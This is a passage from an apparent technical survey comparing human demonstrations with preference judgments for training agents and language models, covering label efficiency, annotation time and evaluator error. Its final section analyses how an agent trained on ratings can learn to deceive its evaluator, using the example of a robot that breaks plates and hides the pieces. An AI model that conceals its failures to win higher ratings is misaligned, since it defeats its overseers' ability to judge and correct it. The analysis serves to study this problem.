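*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) reports the largest apparent saving for a language model. Its method, ADPO, is based on direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the language model's own probabilities imply a reward for each response. For each pair of responses, ADPO predicts which one people would prefer. If it is confident, it trains on its own prediction, called a pseudo-label. Otherwise, it asks for a label. In the main experiment, it asked whenever its confidence was below about 82%.

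They also prove an upper limit on the number of questions a simpler algorithm asks. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features, and that the best response to any prompt scores at least Δ higher than every other response, except for ties. The limit grows with *d*²/Δ² and doesn't depend on how many prompts the algorithm sees. Halving Δ could therefore quadruple the limit. The proof doesn't cover ADPO, because a language model's reward isn't a simple weighted sum.

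In the experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on about 62,000 pairs of responses. The score is an average over six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning from preferences | 0 | 57.29 |
| Ordinary DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| Ordinary DPO, all labels | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Uncertain pairs only, no pseudo-labels | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |
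| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

ADPO did slightly better than ordinary DPO with about half the labels, though in their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, Ji, He and Gu claim only that it matches DPO. But ordinary DPO had improved almost as much after 35,700 labels as after 62,000, so stopping early would have saved over 40% of the labels.

The choice of questions doesn't seem to explain ADPO's remaining advantage either. When the model trained only on the pairs it was uncertain about, it scored slightly lower than ordinary DPO with fewer labels. The advantage appeared only when the model also trained on its own confident predictions. The advantage was also concentrated in one test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Without that test, ADPO would average 61.70 and ordinary DPO 62.01.

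It is also unclear whether any human effort was involved. Nobody answered questions during the experiment, because ADPO looked up the answers in an existing dataset. Ji, He and Gu describe the answers as human preferences, but the dataset is probably a version of UltraFeedback. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback. GPT-4 is an imperfect substitute for people. According to *UltraFeedback* (2023), it agreed with individual human annotators 59.7% of the time on 400 sampled pairs, with ties allowed.

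*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tested different ways of selecting two of several responses to each prompt for comparison, including random choice, again with a language model as the judge. Random pairs produced a slightly worse reward model than the selection procedure from UltraFeedback, but a slightly better language model. The language model's average gain on four tests was 0.046 with random pairs and 0.036 with the UltraFeedback procedure, on a scale from 0 to 1. The differences are small, but they fit Hu and colleagues' finding that the questions that most improve a reward model may not be those that most improve the policy.

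### Demonstrations on request

Choosing questions can bring evaluators closer to the limit of one bit per comparison, but even at that limit they would convey far less information per hour than demonstrators.

Supporters of demonstrations can also reply that an agent can choose when to ask for one. The household robot might clear most of the table by itself, then ask its owner to take over when it reaches a wine glass unlike any it has seen. The owner would demonstrate only the part that the robot can't do, in a situation that the robot's own actions had led to. This answers the objection that demonstrators have to guess what the agent still needs to learn.

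In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a robot asks a person to take control when its situation is unfamiliar or when it estimates that it is likely to fail. The designer sets a target for how often the robot asks, and the robot adjusts its thresholds to match. In a user study, ten people supervised three simulated robots while also doing a separate task that required concentration. The robots performed 80% better, and the people did 58% better at their own task, than with the next best algorithm.

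The study used real people and measured how much effort supervision took as well as what the robots learned. However, the algorithms it compared all learned from human demonstrations, so it can't show whether an hour of requested demonstrations is more useful than an hour of well-chosen comparisons. A person who takes over also has to be able to do the task, so this approach wouldn't help teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip.

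### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would vary what people supply and who chooses the situations, while keeping the task and starting policy the same. Some participants would compare clips and others would give demonstrations. In each group, the agent would choose the situations for half of the participants. The rest of the comparison group would see random pairs from the agent's recent behaviour, because random pairs from its whole history would be too weak a baseline. The rest of the demonstration group would choose what to demonstrate.

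Everyone would get the same amount of time, and waiting for the agent to find a question, which took up much of the DemPref sessions, would count toward it. The task should be one that ordinary people can do reasonably well, such as guiding a robot arm around obstacles. Other people would then judge the resulting agents without knowing how each was trained.

The advocates' argument succeeds only if evaluators who answer questions the agent chooses produce better agents than evaluators who answer random questions, and better agents than people who demonstrate when the agent asks. If requested demonstrations worked best, letting the agent choose might still save a lot of human effort, but it would not be a reason to prefer feedback over demonstrations.

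## Whether judging is easier than demonstrating

Advocates of interactive feedback also argue that people find it easier to judge behaviour than to produce it. "Easier" could mean that a judgment takes less time, less mental effort or less skill, and judging can be easier in one of these senses but not the others. Someone who can't play the piano may be able to say which of two pianists played a half-hour sonata better. But they have to listen for an hour to make that judgment, while a pianist who knows the piece can demonstrate it in half an hour.

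### What the analogy with computation supports

Leike and colleagues compare judging with checking a proposed round trip through a set of towns, and performing with finding one. They write the agent's problem as

$$\exists x.\ \varphi(x)$$

which means that some behaviour *x* meets the condition φ. The agent has to find *x*, while the evaluator only has to check whether a given *x* meets the condition.

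The analogy shows that someone can recognise a solution without being able to find one, and that the gap in difficulty between finding and checking may grow enormously as problems get larger. But it concerns the hardest cases. If a ring road passes through every town, anyone can find a round trip about as quickly as they can check it. Many tasks people want robots to do are similarly easy for people, who can clear a dinner table without searching through alternatives.

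Checking a proposed route is also quick because the condition is exact and the route contains all the information the checker needs. People judging an AI agent's work may lack either of these. For example, a video of a robot doesn't show how hard it gripped a glass, and nobody has an exact condition for what makes a research report good.

The difficulty also depends on the question. Suppose the traveller wants the shortest round trip through 20 towns. They can compare two trips by adding up the 20 distances in each, but nobody knows a quick general way to confirm that a trip is the shortest possible. This favours comparisons, because an evaluator can say which of two attempts is better without knowing how good the best attempt would be.

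### Time and effort in teaching robots

Hirota and colleagues had ten users teach a robot to pick up a spoon, with each user giving 20 comparisons and 20 typed comments. Comments took less time, even including the typing, because users had to watch two trajectories instead of one to make a comparison and sometimes hesitated between them. Nine users were satisfied with the time efficiency of comments, and only one with that of comparisons. Yet eight users found comparisons convenient, while six found comments convenient.

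Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, compared two kinds of rating. One group of 20 online participants rated how well a robot was doing, from 0 to 100, and another group of 20 estimated what percentage of the task it had completed. Sessions took about 23 minutes for the first group and 22 for the second, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.442). The groups also gave similar answers on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration.

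The two questions were about equally easy but produced very different answers. In a second study, with 36 participants, a robot that was supposed to make tea dropped the cup at the beginning and carried on. At the last step, the average quality rating was 91 and the average progress estimate was 23. A reward model trained on those quality ratings could learn to reward stirring without a cup.

Demonstrations can take a lot of effort, but how much depends on the task. In *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk* (2019), people who had steered a robot arm remotely filled in a workload questionnaire with six scales of up to 21 points each. Their total scores averaged 51.5 for laying out laundry, 53.9 for searching for an object and 76.9 for stacking a tower. No one judged the robot's behaviour on these tasks, so we can't tell from the scores whether judging would have been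 less work.

The DemPref study by Palan and colleagues is closer to a direct test. Its participants didn't find the combined method significantly easier than demonstrations alone, but that method also included a demonstration, and the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

People may also prefer to give different kinds of input at different stages. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (2013), five users taught a Baxter robot to handle groceries at a checkout. On average, they spent 5.5 minutes per task, re-ranked the robot's suggestions about three times and corrected its arm by hand about twice. Re-ranking was popular for the easier tasks. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), when a robot was still far from doing what participants wanted after two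 demonstrations, they chose to demonstrate the whole task again rather than judge or correct its attempts.

### Skill at the task and skill at judging it

Forty passers-by in a university building also took part in the work by Yu and colleagues. In sessions of about 15 minutes, each person steered a robot arm to fetch a topping and pour it onto ice cream, then rated their own demonstration. Their demonstrations used different strategies and could succeed despite including mistakes and exploratory movements. Novices can therefore demonstrate a simple task, but a learner that copies every movement will also copy their experiments with the controls.

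Driving is a better case for judging, because even skilled drivers may demonstrate something they don't want. Bıyık's claim that people want a car to drive more timidly than they do is based on a simulator study, *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018). Over 80% of users in the study preferred the style they thought was their own, but many of them were wrong about which one that was. In a later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), only some participants preferred a style like their own. Most preferred a passive style that adapted to oncoming traffic.

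However, 50% of the participants in the later study only partly noticed the differences between the driving styles, and another 3% didn't notice them at all. People can judge a car's lane position without any driving skill, but they need some skill at noticing it. Still, these studies show that a person's driving can be a poor guide to their preferences, which is a reason to ask for judgments even if judging isn't easier than demonstrating.

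### Written answers and professional work

The best evidence on how long each task takes comes from *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), because the same trained labellers wrote summaries of book passages and compared summaries written by a model. They took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two. Including reading time, a demonstration took about 6.5 minutes and a single comparison took about 4 minutes, which is about 40% less.

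The saving was larger when a labeller read a passage once and then compared three summaries of it in every possible pair. Spreading the reading time over three comparisons should have cut the time for each to 2.3 minutes, but it fell to 1.8, perhaps because the labellers didn't have to study each summary afresh for every pair. The time per comparison somewhat overstates the gain, because three summaries can be ranked in only six orders, so the three answers together supply at most log₂ 6, or 2.58, bits instead of 3.

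Long texts take much longer to compare than short video clips. For *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long responses to a difficult query, while the contractors who compared Atari clips took three to five seconds. For *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), workers took about 6 minutes to compare all six pairs of four answers to a question. Another project had reported that writing one answer took about 15 minutes.

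*GDPval* (2025) tests AI models on professional work such as writing reports and other documents. Experts in the relevant occupation compare the results without knowing who or what produced them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports that an expert takes an average of 404 minutes to do one of these tasks and 109 minutes to review the result.

| Work | Time to judge | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|
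| Summary of a book passage, one comparison | 4 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| Summary of a book passage, three comparisons at once | 1.8 minutes each | 6.5 minutes |
| Answer to a question, six comparisons at once | 1 minute each | 15 minutes, in another project |
| Professional task in GDPval | 109 minutes | 404 minutes |

Judging was quicker in every row, but the GDPval evaluators were professionals in the same field, so judging those tasks didn't reduce the skill needed. *Counting the Bandages* also points out that if an expert has to review every draft, even a model that writes instantly can make the work at most 404/109, or 3.7, times as fast.

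### Cost per item and total cost

An item that takes less time can still cost more in total if the learner needs many more of them. If the learner needs $n_c$ comparisons at $t_c$ minutes each, or $n_d$ demonstrations at $t_d$ minutes each, comparisons save time only when

$$n_c t_c < n_d t_d$$

Suppose the owner of the household robot needs 5 minutes to demonstrate clearing the table, including putting the plates back, and 20 seconds to compare two clips. One demonstration then takes as long as 15 comparisons. If the robot needed 40 demonstrations to learn the task, they would take the owner 3 hours and 20 minutes. Teaching it with 4,000 comparisons would take over 22 hours, even though each one is easy. But if the robot started with a decent policy and needed only 400 comparisons, they would take about 2 hours and 13 minutes.

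Wu and colleagues measured this trade-off for summaries of book passages. They trained some models by behavioural cloning alone, and others by cloning on fewer demonstrations and then reinforcement learning from about as many comparisons. At 6.5 minutes per demonstration and 1.8 per comparison, the human time works out as follows.

| Training data | Human time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,083 hours | Comparable to the row below |
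| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 692 hours | Comparable to the row above |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,167 hours | Worse than the row below |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 1,383 hours | Significantly better than the row above |

Comparisons reduced the human time by 36% in both cases, and with the larger amount of data they also produced better summaries. This counts against the argument that demonstrations are a better use of people's time because they convey more information. Wu and colleagues estimate that a written summary could contain thousands of bits, compared with less than one for each comparison, yet comparisons were more useful once the model was fairly good. The results don't show that comparisons would save time from the beginning, since every model had first learned from at least 5,000 demonstrations.

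Annotating demonstrations takes longer per demonstration but can save time overall. In *Learning Memory Mechanisms for Decision Making through Demonstrations* (2024), an agent had to remember things it had seen earlier in a game. Recording a demonstration took 50 seconds, and marking which earlier moments mattered for later ones took another 127. An ordinary network needed 16,000 demonstrations to succeed every time, which would take a person 222 hours to record. With 4,000 demonstrations, 400 of them annotated, the total was about 70 hours. The paper's estimate of a 16-fold saving leaves out the time needed to record the 4,000 demonstrations. Including it reduces the saving to about threefold.

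A robot could itself weigh how much effort each kind of teaching takes. *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) describes INQUIRE, a system that chooses between asking for a demonstration, a correction, a comparison or a yes-or-no judgment. It estimates how much it would learn from each and can account for the physical or mental load on the teacher. With simulated teachers, it learned more accurate rewards than methods that used only one kind of question or switched between kinds in a fixed order. The best choice for a real person would depend on how much effort each kind takes, which user studies have barely measured.

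### Long runs by AI agents

Judging saves the time it takes to produce something, but usually not the time it takes to understand the material. Wu and colleagues' labellers needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarise it. An evaluator who had to read the book before comparing two summaries would save less than 8% of that total. Comparing many summaries of the same book would save more, but Wu and colleagues found it hard to get people to write several distinct ones.

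AI agents that carry out long tasks create a similar problem. A computer-use agent operates ordinary software, and a single run may contain hundreds of clicks and keystrokes. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) explains that these runs are hard to evaluate because the verdict depends on the agent's path as well as the computer's final state. For example, an agent might delete a colleague's file and then submit the right expense claim, and an evaluator who saw only the claim would approve the run.

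In *Counsel* (2026), annotators checked errors that an AI judge had flagged in agents' runs. They took about 20 minutes per run on τ-bench, which tests customer service agents, and about 30 minutes on DA-Code, which tests data analysis. Judging more technical material took longer in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), where three experts compared 40 pairs of plans and programs for testing AI agents and averaged 68 minutes per pair. The experts had at least three years' experience and two hours' training for the study.

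Performing a computer task may be quicker than judging someone else's attempt. Professional annotators recorded 850 runs for *AgentHorizon* (2026), totaling 166 hours of video, or just under 12 minutes per run. Watching two such runs at normal speed would take over 23 minutes. However, the annotators' employer reported an annotation effort of 4 per run, apparently in hours, and the annotators also had to design the tasks. Demonstrating is slow if people have to invent the tasks, though evaluators also need tasks for the agent to attempt.

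The tasks came in pairs that differed only slightly, so that doing one when asked for the other would be a misunderstanding, a harmful side effect or a critical mistake. An evaluator who skimmed the run could easily miss the difference. Runs that differ too much are also hard to compare, so DeepMind's raters marked moments within a single episode.

Mistakes may also take time to show. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) had annotators mark both the step that caused a failure and the first step at which it became visible. If an agent copies the wrong figure into a spreadsheet and emails the total 80 steps later, a clip of the copying may look fine. Short clips are quick to judge, but they work badly for errors like this. Even watching the whole run won't help when the consequences appear only after it ends.

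### Whether assistance helps

Wu and colleagues made it possible to judge book summaries without reading the books. Their model summarised short passages, then summarised those summaries, and so on until it had covered the whole book. At each level, the evaluators saw only the text the model had been given. They could give a judgment or demonstration in less than a fiftieth of the time needed by someone who had to read the book. This is a working example of the assisted evaluation that Leike and colleagues proposed.

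The assistance also hid some errors. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the model summarised this as a proposal of marriage. The wider context shows that the request was for a dance, but an evaluator who saw only the passage couldn't know that. Leike and colleagues had warned that if splitting up an evaluation leaves something out, the agent can get it wrong without penalty. Evaluators also agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Over 5% of the best model's book summaries scored 6 out of 7, but its summaries were on average much worse than those written by people.

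Agents can also supply evidence for evaluators to check. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to answer questions by searching the web and quoting passages that supported its answers. Labellers could then check a claim against the quotation without doing their own research. The researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons, and labellers preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. The researchers didn't measure how much time the quotations saved. A quotation can also support a claim that the rest of the page contradicts.

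Written criteria may make judgments more consistent. Ten graduate students in AI used rubrics to label computer-use runs for *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, and pairs of them agreed 89% to 99% of the time on whether the agent had finished the task. For *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators using criteria written for each case agreed on 210 of 216 runs. By contrast, *GDPval* reports 71% agreement between experts comparing professional work.

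Rubrics may not explain the whole difference, because deciding whether an agent finished a task is a narrower question than deciding which report is better. Agreement can also be high because most runs have the same outcome. For one of the computer-use agents, annotators agreed 98.6% of the time, but people guessing with the same pass rates would have agreed about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was still between 0.77 and 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement. None of these figures includes the time needed to write the rubrics.

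AI judges save more time by replacing the human evaluator. In *iOSWorld* (2026), an AI judge and human graders agreed in 89% of 128 runs on whether a phone agent had succeeded. On GDPval, an automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, only 5 percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. But people still have to check AI judges. In *Counsel*, reviewing errors that an AI had already flagged took people 20 to 30 minutes per run. The study had no comparison group working without the flags, so we can't tell whether they saved time.

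Asking evaluators for comments can get more training data from the time they already spend reading. In the 2025 study of long responses, annotators took 419 seconds per comparison when they only chose a response, and 455 seconds (9% more) when they also marked the parts they liked and disliked. A language model then rewrote the disliked parts, which turned one comparison into about ten training pairs. Comments on an agent's work can also be quick to write. In *MINT* (2023), a turn of written feedback took 96 seconds on average and cost about $90 per 100 turns.

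A few comments can be worth considerable effort if they apply to many cases. In *Memento No More* (2025), experts wrote hints to correct types of mistake that AI agents kept making. Each hint took about 19 minutes, with 5 spent reading a failed run and the rest writing and testing the hint. The 24 hints for one set of office tasks took 7.6 hours.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) compared comments with demonstrations directly. For each of 5,000 online posts, the same annotator compared two summaries, described the most important fault in a third and wrote an ideal summary. A language model used the comments to revise the faulty summaries, and the researchers trained another model to imitate the revisions. This second model did as well as or better than one trained on the annotators' own summaries, whatever the amount of data.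 Adding a reward model trained on the comparisons improved the summaries further, and evaluators preferred them to human ones 50.8% of the time.

The annotators could leave the rewriting to a model only because a capable one already existed. In a simpler test, Scheurer and colleagues asked models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence. The largest models, with 175 billion parameters, did this exactly right in 36% to 39% of cases, and none of the smaller ones did so in more than about 8%.

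## How much human error each method tolerates

Advocates of interactive feedback also argue that the evaluator need not be an expert. People who play Pong badly can still see who won each point, so they may judge the game perfectly even though their demonstrations would be poor. Lack of skill matters only if it leads to wrong judgments, and the harm then depends on the kind of mistake. Random mistakes, such as those caused by tiredness or pressing the wrong button, average out over many answers. But an evaluator who approves every plate that reaches the sink, because the video is too blurred to show cracks, makes the same mistake every time, and collecting more answers from that person won't correct it.

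### Random mistakes in judgments

Suppose the owner of the household robot would prefer clip A to clip B with probability *p* when paying attention, but a random fraction *e* of the owner's answers come out reversed. The recorded answers then favour A with probability

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If a fraction *e* of the answers are wrong, the mistakes multiply the better clip's margin by 1 − 2*e*. The better clip stays ahead as long as *e* is below one half. At one half the answers are random, and above it the reward model learns the opposite of what the owner wants.

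A smaller margin takes more answers to detect. The share of *n* answers that favour A typically differs from its true value by about 1/(2√*n*), so halving this difference takes four times as many answers. If the margin shrinks to 1 − 2*e* times its original size, detecting it therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many answers.

For example, if *p* is 70% and the owner reverses 20% of answers, about 62% of the recorded answers will favour A. This cuts the margin over an even split from 20 percentage points to 12. With 100 answers, the typical sampling error is 5 points, so the margin falls from four times that error to 2.4 times. Restoring the original ratio would take about 278 answers.

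| Answers reversed | Margin that remains | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1.2 times as many |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times as many |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times as many |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times as many |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times as many |

Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance of a random answer. A random answer is right half the time, so this means 5% of answers are reversed. Their correction replaces the predicted probability P with 0.9P + 0.05, which is the formula above with *e* equal to 0.05. This keeps the reward model from treating a clear preference with a few errors as a weak preference, but it can't recover the information lost to those errors.

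Using non-experts can make sense when their answers are cheap. Non-experts who got 20% of their answers backwards would need about 14 hours to teach an agent as much as a specialist could with five hours of perfect answers. At the US minimum wage, those 14 hours would cost about $100, compared with $500 for a specialist paid $100 an hour.

However, the formula assumes that mistakes are equally likely on every pair of clips. An overall error rate of 10% could mean that the owner is always wrong about a tenth of the pairs, such as those in which the robot's arm hides the plate. The reward model would then learn the wrong order for those pairs, no matter how many answers the owner gave. An evaluator's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to predict how good the resulting agent will be.

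Disagreement can also look like error. If one member of a household wants the table cleared quickly and another wants it done gently, their combined answers to a question about speed may split evenly, as they would if both were guessing. Bıyık points out that no single reward can represent people with different objectives. He models their preferences as a mixture of several rewards and learns this mixture by asking people to rank more than two trajectories at a time.

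### Human answers and synthetic answers

Synthetic labels contain no mistakes, so comparing them with human labels shows how much human error reduces efficiency in practice. On the simulated robotics tasks of 2017, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. According to the formula, reversing about 15% of labels would halve their efficiency. One of the researchers supplied the human labels for two of the eight tasks because there was no time to use contractors.

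On most of the Atari games in the same study, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. They often did only as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels, which corresponds to reversing about 11% of answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest other possible reasons for this gap. Different contractors may have judged the same run by different standards, and they worked at uneven rates, so too many labels may have covered the same stage of training.

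Ibarz and colleagues estimated that their contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of comparisons, which should raise the number of labels needed by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6. When they added random mistakes to synthetic labels at similar rates, most games were little affected, but performance fell considerably on Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game, so few comparisons are informative, and a mistake in one of those may matter more.

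Human labels gave poor results on Pong and Breakout because the contractors favoured hitting the ball over scoring points. This preference was not a random mistake, so more of the same answers would have taught the agent the same wrong goal. On Q\*bert, contractors judging short clips missed small differences, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but the rewards learned from their answers still followed the true score well over 1,000 steps.

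Human judgment can also improve on a written score. On the Ant task, a simulated four-legged robot learned better from human labels than from synthetic ones, apparently because evaluators were asked to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The written score also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

### Ratings that depend on the agent's current skill

A person may rate the same action differently as the agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by asking online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing any green ones. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (harshest punishment) to 50 (greatest praise).

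The dog's behaviour was in fact fixed in advance. On the first two attempts, some participants saw it run straight across the green squares, others saw it take a long way round, and the rest saw it take the shortest permitted route. On the third, all participants saw it take the long way round. The table shows how they rated the first step of that third attempt, which was the same for everyone.

| The dog's first two attempts | Mean rating | Median rating |
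|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Took the long way round | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants tended to praise a step when it improved on the agent's current behaviour and punish it otherwise. This is a sensible way to teach, since it steers the agent towards better behaviour. But it misleads an algorithm that treats each rating as a fixed reward for the action, because early praise would still count in favour of an action that the person now wants the agent to abandon. People also praise a good action less once the agent has learned it, which may lead an algorithm to unlearn the action.

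MacGlashan and colleagues therefore treat a rating as an estimate of the action's advantage, which is how much better it is than what the agent usually does:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Q(s, a) is the total reward expected after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and V(s) is the total expected from the agent's usual behaviour. An action's advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose the routes are worth 0 across the green squares, 6 the long way round and 10 by the shortest permitted path. The long way then has an advantage of 6 for a dog that always crosses the green squares, −4 for a dog that always takes the shortest permitted path, and 0 for a dog that already takes the long way. Participants punished that last dog too, so they seem to have compared its behaviour with what they wanted as well as with what it had done before.

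The COACH algorithm adjusts an agent's policy directly from a person's ratings of its actions. Its developers used it to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended it to learning from raw images in Minecraft. But Shah, Halpern and colleagues found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) that COACH can perform poorly even when each rating is the action's true advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the agent's average behaviour. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for three kinds of feedback, including ratings that ignore the agent's current skill.

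Comparisons should avoid much of this problem, because the evaluator judges two clips against each other rather than against what they expect of the agent. An answer given in the first hour of training should therefore still be valid in the last.

### Mistakes in demonstrations

If a demonstrator takes a wrong action 5% of the time, the policy that minimises the behavioural cloning loss also gives wrong actions a 5% probability. A policy with that error rate would make 20 decisions without a mistake only 36% of the time. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because the policy would only learn to match the 5% error rate more precisely.

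If the policy always takes its most probable action instead, random slips disappear as long as the right action is still the most common one in each situation, but habitual mistakes remain. In practice, a cloned policy usually does about as well as the demonstrator does on average, according to *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019). At best, if the mistakes are spread almost evenly at random, it does slightly better.

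Poor demonstrations can still be useful if the learner knows which are worse. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to train a reward model to give higher-ranked demonstrations higher total reward, then trains a policy on that reward. Suppose the household robot's owner clears two plates in one run, four in another and six in a third. A cloned policy would clear about four, but a reward model that learned to value plates in the sink would score a run with ten plates above anything the owner did.

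In the main Atari tests, partly trained agents supplied 12 demonstrations per game, which the researchers ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games, averaging 221 against 32 on Breakout and 587 against 84 on Enduro. In the eighth game, Hero, it scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. A form of cloning that learned from the images alone did worse than the average demonstration on every game. When human novices supplied the demonstrations, again ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best person in three of five games.

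On the simulated one-legged robot, T-REX also tolerated up to about 15% of pairs being ranked in the wrong order. This is well below the limit of one half for random mistakes, but the conditions were harder because nine demonstrations form only 36 pairs, which left no further answers to offset a wrong one. Each wrong pair also mislabelled all the short clips that T-REX cut from it.

The researchers then asked online workers to rank the Atari demonstrations. Six workers judged each pair, and the researchers used the most common answer. These answers were right only 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game, yet T-REX outperformed the demonstrator on five of eight games. If the workers had made mistakes independently, each would have had to be wrong about 33% to 45% of the time to leave so many errors after the vote. They may have been close to guessing, since all the demonstrations were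 fairly poor, or they may have shared misconceptions, which voting can't remove.

T-REX's rankings are human judgments, so its success is partly evidence for teaching agents through judgments. A second method, D-REX, needs only the demonstrations. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, then makes that policy take random actions increasingly often. Assuming that more randomness means worse behaviour, it ranks the resulting runs automatically and learns a reward from the ranking. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, including the first four in this table.

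| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Cloned policy | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 29.8 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 83.4 | 247.9 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 530 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930 | 426.5 | 1,122.5 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 |

These scores are for the best of three training runs, which the researchers picked using the true score. A user without that score would have to choose some other way. The demonstrations also came from partly trained agents, whose mistakes may differ from people's. If a person always carries plates the long way round the table, random actions will disrupt that habit along with the useful behaviour, and D-REX may learn to reward the long route.

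The D-REX paper also proves when a learned reward is good enough to surpass the demonstrator. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, it is sufficient that

$$J^* - J_D > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\epsilon_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

J\* is the best possible performance and J_D is the demonstrator's. On the right, ε_Φ measures how far the trained policy's behaviour is from the best policy's, ε_max is the largest error in the learned reward at any step, and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99 and the reward is never wrong by more than 0.01, the last term is 2. The demonstrator must then fall short of the best possible performance by more than 2 plus ε_Φ. Poor demonstrators are therefore easier to surpass, provided the learner can still infer what they were trying to do.

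A more recent method, from *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), uses differences in skill between demonstrators. Suppose one person acts well in 15% of recorded moments and another in 5%, and both supply the same amount of data. A good action then has a 75% chance of coming from the more skilled person, while a poor action has a 47% chance. A network's estimate of who took an action is therefore some evidence of how good the action was. The algorithm alternates between estimating the quality of the actions and the skill of the demonstrators, then uses the quality estimates to train a policy.

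In simulated control tasks, this method worked better than earlier ones, both when the demonstrators' shares of good actions ranged from 10% to 90% and when they all fell between 5% and 15%. Its agents did about as well as agents trained on the good actions alone. The method needs a little help from an expert to tell which kind of action is good, and it can't work if all the demonstrators are equally skilled. It also assumes that all their poor actions follow the same pattern, which may not be true of people with different bad habits.

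### Evaluators who are misled

A demonstrator's bad habit should appear in a cloned policy about as often as in the recordings. If the owner hides a broken plate behind the counter in one of 100 recordings, the robot should do so about 1% of the time. An evaluator's blind spot can have a much larger effect. If the owner doesn't notice hidden plates when judging the robot, hiding them earns a high score, and reinforcement learning will make the robot do it more often.

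Suppose one in 1,000 of the robot's possible ways of clearing the table would fool the owner into rating it above all those that don't fool them. An owner who watched a few random attempts would almost certainly not see one. But if the robot tries 1,000 ways at random and keeps the one with the highest rating, it has a 63% chance of choosing one that fools the owner. With 5,000 tries, the chance is over 99%. The better the agent is at finding behaviour the owner approves of, the more likely it is to find behaviour that only looks good. A KL penalty can limit this search, but it doesn't correct the owner's judgment.

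Evaluators can be misled even if they correctly judge everything they see. Suppose a run is worth 10 to the owner if nothing breaks and −5 if something does. The robot can work slowly, break something in 2% of runs, and leave the pieces where the owner can see them. Or it can rush, break something in 20% of runs, and sweep the pieces behind the counter.

| | Working slowly | Rushing and hiding the pieces |
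|---|---|---|
| True average value | 9.7 | 7 |
| Average value as the owner sees it | 9.7 | 10 |

The robot learns to rush. At best, the reward model learns the owner's estimate of a run's value from what was visible:

$$\hat{R}(o) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid o]$$

The owner estimates what a run is really worth, R, from what they see, *o*. The robot can raise this estimate by doing the job better or by changing what the owner sees. More answers from the owner won't help tell these apart, because runs that look the same get the same estimate.

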